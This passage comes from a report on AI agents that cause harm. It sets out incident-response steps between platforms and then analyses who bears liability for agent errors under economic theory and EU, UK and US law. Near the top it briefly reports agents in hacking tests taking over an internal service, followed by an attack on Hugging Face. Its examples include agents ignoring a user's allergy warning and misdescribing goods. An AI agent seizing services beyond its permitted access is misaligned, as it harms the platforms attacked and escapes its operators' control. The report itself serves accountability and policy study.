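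2. **Warn every platform that may be affected within 24 hours.** The clock starts when there is credible evidence, even if the cause is still unknown. Label the notice as preliminary, so that a false alarm costs the recipient an hour or two of checking rather than a public scare.
3. **Contact a person.** Use the duty officer's number in the responsibility record and follow up in writing. If nobody confirms receipt within two hours, call the next person on the list. A public tip-off address is a last resort.
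4. **Say what would help the recipient search its logs.** Give the agents' identifiers, the accounts and server names they used, and the times with their time zone. Also state what the agents accessed, what is still unknown and who can answer questions. A recipient searching only 18 June in Australian time would have missed the Medicare breach.
5. **Compare records.** Each side looks for the other's identifiers in its own log. If the companies are competitors or expect to sue each other, an outside investigator can do the matching without giving either side the other's full log.
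6. **Pass the warning on.** The platform tells users whose data or credentials may be at risk, and a hosting company tells the affected customer. One named person at each company decides when to inform regulators and the public. That person should not run the team whose agent caused the incident.
7. **Approve the restart separately.** The owner of each failed control shows that it works again, and the people named in the record then decide whether the agent can return. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

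A platform that finds the problem first follows the same steps in the other direction. If it can't identify the operator, it can publish enough detail for the operator to recognise its own agent, as Hugging Face partly did on 16 July. The companies should send each other two test notices a year, including one at a weekend, and record how long it takes to reach someone who can stop an agent.

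## Who pays for the harm

When an agent buys the wrong phone, liability law determines who bears the cost. A responsibility record only identifies who must explain the failure and repair it. Liability law also affects how often such mistakes happen, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

### The cheapest way to avoid harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have prevented it for the least money. *Who Moderates the Moderators*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that the law sometimes holds intermediaries responsible for this reason, even when someone else caused the harm.

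Suppose an order that goes wrong can cost the user $100. The platform can reduce the risk by spending $2 per order on checks, and the agent's operator can do so by spending $3.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $10 | $10 |
| Platform only | $2 | 4% | $4 | $6 |
| Operator only | $3 | 5% | $5 | $8 |
| Both | $5 | 0.5% | $0.50 | $5.50 |

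If only one company could act, it should be the platform. But the total cost is lowest when both act, and a company has no financial reason to act if the other pays for all the harm. If the platform pays, the operator spends nothing, the platform spends $2, and the total is $6. If the operator pays, the platform does nothing and the total is $8.

No fixed split of the damages gives both companies enough reason to take care either. If the platform takes care, the operator's care costs $3 and prevents another $3.50 of expected harm, so the operator would have to bear at least 86% of the harm for its care to be worth the money. If the operator takes care, the platform's care costs $2 and prevents another $4.50 of expected harm, so the platform would have to bear at least 44%. Those shares add up to 130%, but a split can only divide 100% of the damages.

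*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses accidents that two parties can each make less likely. One solution is to make the first party liable unless the second was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. In Shavell's analysis, the second party is the victim, who bears the loss if negligent. Here, the second party is the operator, and a negligent operator would have to compensate the user.

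Suppose a court considers the operator's $3 of checks reasonable. An operator that skips them faces $4 of expected damages if the platform is careful and $10 if it isn't, so spending $3 is cheaper either way. The platform can then expect the operator to be careful. The platform's own checks cost $0.50 and cut its expected damages from $5 to $2, so it takes care too. The total cost of checks and expected damages falls to $5.50. Making the operator liable, with a defence for the platform's negligence, has the same effect in this example.

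The defence works only if courts can tell what care was reasonable, which is hard while nobody agrees on how thoroughly an operator should check its agent's purchases. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested a simpler test. A court would put the loss on whoever was best placed to compare the costs of care with the harm and act on the result, instead of calculating those costs itself. This test is close to asking who could see and stop the harm.

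Shavell also pointed out that liability affects how much of a risky activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. If a careful operator pays nothing, it has no reason to consider the remaining $0.50 of expected harm when it decides how many orders its agents will place. No ordinary liability rule gets both parties' care and activity levels exactly right.

### When the seller can't pay

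The example assumes that both companies can pay. On a marketplace, the person most responsible may have little money or may disappear. Economists call such a person judgment-proof, because winning a lawsuit against them recovers little or nothing.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models this problem with a platform that connects businesses with users. Some businesses are safe and some are harmful, and only the businesses know which they are. The harmful ones earn more from each interaction but are more likely to hurt users. The platform charges businesses a fee per interaction and can spend money on auditing, which finds and blocks some of the harmful ones. In the basic version, users can't refuse an interaction, much as people on a social network can't choose which advertisements they see.

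Suppose, using invented numbers that fit the model, that an accident costs a user $100 and one business in ten is harmful. A safe business earns $10 per interaction and has a 5% chance of causing an accident. A harmful business earns $20 and has a 30% chance of causing one. On average, society therefore gains $5 from each interaction with a safe business and loses $10 from each interaction with a harmful one.

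| Damages a business can pay | Safe business's profit before the fee | Harmful business's profit before the fee | Result if the platform isn't liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | −$10 | Harmful businesses stay away |
| $50 | $7.50 | $5 | The platform charges $7.50, and harmful businesses stay away |
| $20 | $9 | $14 | Both kinds join, and the platform has no reason to audit |

The turning point is close to $40, the difference in earnings ($10) divided by the difference in risk (25%). Below $40, any fee low enough to attract safe businesses also attracts harmful ones. Between $40 and about $43 with these numbers, the platform could keep harmful businesses out by charging more, but it earns more by letting them in. Making the platform liable leads it to keep them out.

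When businesses can pay only $20, making the platform liable gives it a reason to audit. But the platform shouldn't necessarily pay all of the remaining $80. It collects a $9 fee and would face $24 in expected damages, so it would lose $15 on each harmful interaction. Society loses only $10, so the platform would spend too much on auditing. In this example, the platform should be liable for about $63, which makes its loss $10, the same as society's.

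This is why the result depends so heavily on whether businesses can pay. If they can, the threat of a lawsuit keeps harmful ones away, and platform liability adds nothing. A platform could also make them able to pay by requiring a deposit. With these numbers, a $50 deposit that went to the injured user would be enough to keep harmful businesses away, even though it covers only half the harm.

Hua and Spier then consider shops, where buyers can refuse to buy. If buyers can see how well the platform audits and take all the harm into account, they pay less on a careless platform, which gives the platform enough reason to audit even if it isn't liable. Liability becomes useful again if buyers can't see the auditing, underestimate the danger, or ignore harm to other people.

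Buyers who use AI agents may pay as much on a badly policed marketplace as on a well-policed one, in which case its owner loses little by policing it badly. In Microsoft's simulated market, many agents accepted the first offer they received, and some were fooled by fake awards. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (2025) adds that harm often reaches people outside a platform's network, and that AI has made it more feasible for platforms to monitor for bad actors.

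The model is theoretical and doesn't include a separate company operating the buyer's agent. It also treats the platform as a gatekeeper that may let harmful businesses in, while a real marketplace can use its ranking to steer buyers towards them. Affonso's simulation suggests that a platform can profit from such steering, which strengthens the case for making it pay for some of the harm.

### The European Union

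The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products placed on the market before then remain under a 1985 directive. Member states must put the new rules into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2024), software counts as a product, and the manufacturer of defective software is liable for certain kinds of damage. A claimant doesn't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

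Suppose a purchasing service supplies a clinic with an AI agent. The agent ignores a manager's warning that a nurse is allergic to latex and orders latex gloves, and the nurse has a severe reaction. If a court found the agent defective, the nurse could claim compensation from the purchasing service as the agent's manufacturer. If a defect in the underlying model caused the error, she might also be able to claim from the model's developer as the maker of a component.

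The two companies would be jointly and severally liable, so the nurse could collect the full amount from either. If her losses were €20,000 and the purchasing service had only €5,000, the developer might have to pay the rest. The developer could then try to recover a share from the purchasing service under national law. This rule protects the victim when one company can't pay, but leaves the companies to argue over how to split the cost.

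Several other provisions are important for a harm with many causes:

- **Other people's mistakes.** The companies owe the nurse the same amount even if the manager should have noticed the label. Her own fault could reduce it.
- **Unexpected behaviour.** A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.
- **Evidence.** Once the nurse presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant records. If a company fails to do so, the court presumes that its product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this.
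- **Technical complexity.** A court can also presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- **Updates.** If an update or continued learning substantially modifies an agent, the law treats it as a new product from that time. An agent released in 2025 could therefore come under the new directive later.
- **Disclaimers.** A contract can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

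One defence allows a manufacturer to escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states can remove this defence in some cases.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes, with a partial exception for property also used privately. It also excludes financial loss that doesn't result from one of these harms. The nurse could claim for her reaction, but the clinic couldn't use the directive to recover the $500 it spent on the gloves. The directive won't cover most mistakes by shopping agents, because they cost money without hurting anyone.

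An online marketplace that only connects buyers with traders usually isn't liable under the directive. It can become liable if it leads an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its control, is supplying the product. Even then, it is liable only if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or the business that supplied the product, within a month of the injured person's request.

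The EU's AI Act deals mainly with preventing harm. For systems it classes as high-risk, it puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Another company takes over those duties if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and help it needs. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which could cover a signal controller's AI, but it does not include an ordinary shopping agent.

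The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as traffic management, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A city buying a controller should check which date applies before relying on the supplier's duties.

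The AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation, and in 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability. Proving a breach of the Act could still help a victim, because the Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume a product is defective if it violates safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.

### Britain

The four British regulators in the DRCF issued a joint statement on 30 October 2026. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement explains how existing laws apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will work together. Such a statement can't create a new right to compensation. On 16 November, the regulators sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of companies that bring these agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

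The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. Under the guidance, a service that uses an agent to find deals should also disclose how it ranks results and any links it has with suppliers.

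Makers of agents that handle money may come under a second regulator. On 24 November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial companies. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could fall under financial regulation as their agents begin to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments and make investment decisions.

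### The United States

The United States has no single rule for harm caused by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to adapt existing law. Under agency law, which covers people who act for others, courts are likely to ask whether whoever deployed an AI agent authorised what it did. Victims may also claim that a developer or operator was negligent, or that the agent was a defective product.

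A court allowed discrimination claims against Workday, a human resources software company, to proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. Both Workday and those employers could therefore be directly liable. The court did not rule that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still argue that their system didn't cause the loss or that another party was partly to blame. The law also doesn't determine how a developer and an operator should split the damages.

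Marketplaces have had more protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for content that other people post, though courts disagree about how far this covers a platform's own recommendations. A platform's liability for defective goods can depend on the state. Hua and Spier cite a 2019 federal appeals court decision that Amazon was not a traditional seller and so was not subject to strict liability, which is liability without proof of negligence.

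California's courts reached the opposite conclusion in two later cases, one involving a laptop battery that another company sold and Amazon delivered, the other a hoverboard that an overseas seller shipped directly to the customer. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, concludes that the state's courts look at a platform's practical role in getting a product to the consumer. These decisions concern defective products that injure people or damage property, so they offer little help to a buyer who simply got a bad deal.

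Congress may add duties for the agents themselves. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first.

### One bad phone, party by party

In the earlier phone example, the buyer wanted a second-hand phone in good condition for no more than $300. Suppose the marketplace's AI ranks a cracked phone first, and the seller's agent describes it as flawless. The buyer's agent pays $290 for a phone worth $120, so the buyer loses $170.

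**The seller** is the obvious person to pay, because the phone doesn't match its description. A business seller in Britain is responsible for what its agent told the buyer, and a seller in California can't use the agent's autonomy as a defense. But a lawsuit could easily cost more than $170, and the seller may have closed the account or live abroad.

**The marketplace** has a stronger defence because it didn't write the false description, and both EU and American law protect intermediaries in many such cases. The buyer's claim would be stronger if the marketplace had presented itself as the seller, promised that it had inspected the phone, or ranked the listing first because the seller paid. Under the CMA's approach, hiding that payment could break consumer law, but the buyer might still have to show that the ranking led to the purchase. It is unclear whether the marketplace owes anything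 if it made an honest mistake in ranking the listing.

**The operator of the buyer's agent** may argue that the agent did what the user asked, based on the information it had. A signed mandate for "a phone in good condition, up to $300" would support that argument. The argument is weaker if a photograph in the listing showed the crack and the agent ignored it. In its foresight paper, the DRCF expects providers of agents to respect consumer rights, including minimum standards of quality and protection from unfair contract terms. How carefully an agent must examine a photograph is still unsettled.

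The model's developer may have no contract with the buyer, and without one, negligence law in many countries makes it difficult for the buyer to recover a purely financial loss from the developer. The operator could seek money from the developer, but their contract may set a low limit on the amount.

The most practical way for a buyer to get a refund is through the card issuer. Card networks let customers dispute a purchase that isn't as described. If the dispute succeeds, the issuer refunds the buyer and recovers the money through the seller's bank. That bank takes it from the seller, or bears the loss if the seller can't pay. If the marketplace collected the payment in its own name, the claim goes to the marketplace instead.

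British buyers have an additional right under Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes a credit card company liable alongside the seller for many misdescribed goods costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. The claim can fail, however, if a marketplace stands between the card company and the seller.

The buyer probably wouldn't succeed in claiming that the payment was unauthorised. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the buyer chose the agent and gave it permission to spend. The appeals court that treated Perplexity's assistant as its user's tool was interpreting laws against hacking, so its decision doesn't settle this question.

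The result changes if the seller's agent told the truth. Suppose it described the phone as "good, with a small crack", and the buyer's agent accepted that condition although the user would not have. The seller delivered what it promised and the payment was authorised, so an ordinary card dispute would probably fail. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, calls this kind of purchase "authorized, delivered, and wrong". The user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment company could bear the loss, and Wagman finds no rule for deciding which of them should.

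| What happened | Who probably pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent lied, and the seller can pay | Seller | Pursuing a small claim |
| The seller's agent lied and the seller vanished, after a card payment | Seller's bank or the marketplace, through a card dispute | Proving the phone's condition before the deadline |
| The seller's agent lied and the seller vanished, after a bank transfer | No one clearly, so usually the buyer | No card dispute, and the marketplace may be exempt |
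| The marketplace hid a payment for first place | Possibly the marketplace | Showing that the ranking led to the purchase |
| The buyer's agent ignored a visible crack | Possibly the agent's operator | No settled standard of care |
| The request was vague and nobody lied | No one clearly, so usually the buyer | Nobody broke a definite rule |

The situation in the last row may become common as agents do more shopping. Wagman points out that ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, still requires the user to approve every purchase. Once users approve only a general instruction, more disputes will be about what that instruction meant.

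### What a contract can and can't do

The companies can settle some of these cases in advance by contract. Operators often want terms that make users responsible for everything their agents buy. But Frankfurt Kurnit warns, in the analysis PYMNTS summarises, that agreements between businesses do not bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may reject a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. Contracts are therefore more useful for deciding which company ultimately pays than for avoiding payment.

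Wagman also argues that private standards are weak on liability because every company writing them would prefer that someone else bear the loss. ChatGPT Wallet's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card protections, but these terms do little to help a user whose agent made a poor choice.

Card companies have agreed on such rules before. When they introduced chip cards, they shifted certain counterfeit-card losses to whichever party hadn't adopted the technology. This worked much like Shavell's defence, because a bank or shop could avoid the loss by taking a specific precaution. A similar rule for agents could put certain losses on an operator that doesn't check orders against the user's mandate, or on a marketplace that doesn't list the condition of goods in a machine-readable form.

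For the phone marketplace, an agreement with operators and sellers might work as follows:

1. The marketplace refunds the buyer first, up to $500, and then recovers the money from whoever is responsible. The buyer doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake.
2. The seller pays if the phone doesn't match its description. The marketplace holds the seller's money for a week after delivery so that it can collect.
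3. The operator pays if its agent ignored a condition in the mandate or a defect that the listing clearly disclosed.
4. The marketplace pays if it changed the description, hid a paid ranking or can't identify the seller.
5. If nobody broke a rule, the marketplace and the operator share the loss equally.

An equal split is a poor way to make companies careful, as the $100 example showed. It is acceptable in the last rule because a company reaches that rule only after taking every precaution in the agreement. An operator might still object that it would be paying refunds to customers who changed their minds. The companies could exclude those cases, or limit each user to a few refunds a year.

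### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims when a seller or small operator can't. A marketplace could require operators to carry it before their agents can buy. Wagman argues that clear liability rules would help create a market for this insurance, because insurers can price a risk once they know who is liable for it. But insurance can also make policyholders less careful, so insurers usually make them bear part of each loss and charge them more after claims.

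Agents are difficult to insure because those running on the same model can all fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance per year of a $500 loss. It should expect to pay about $5,000 a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely have more than 20 claims, or $10,000, in a year. But if all the operators use the same model and a faulty update affects every agent, it could face $500,000 of claims in one year and none in most others. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available. Before setting a premium, it should therefore ask which model each agent runs on, and limit how many of its customers depend on the same one.
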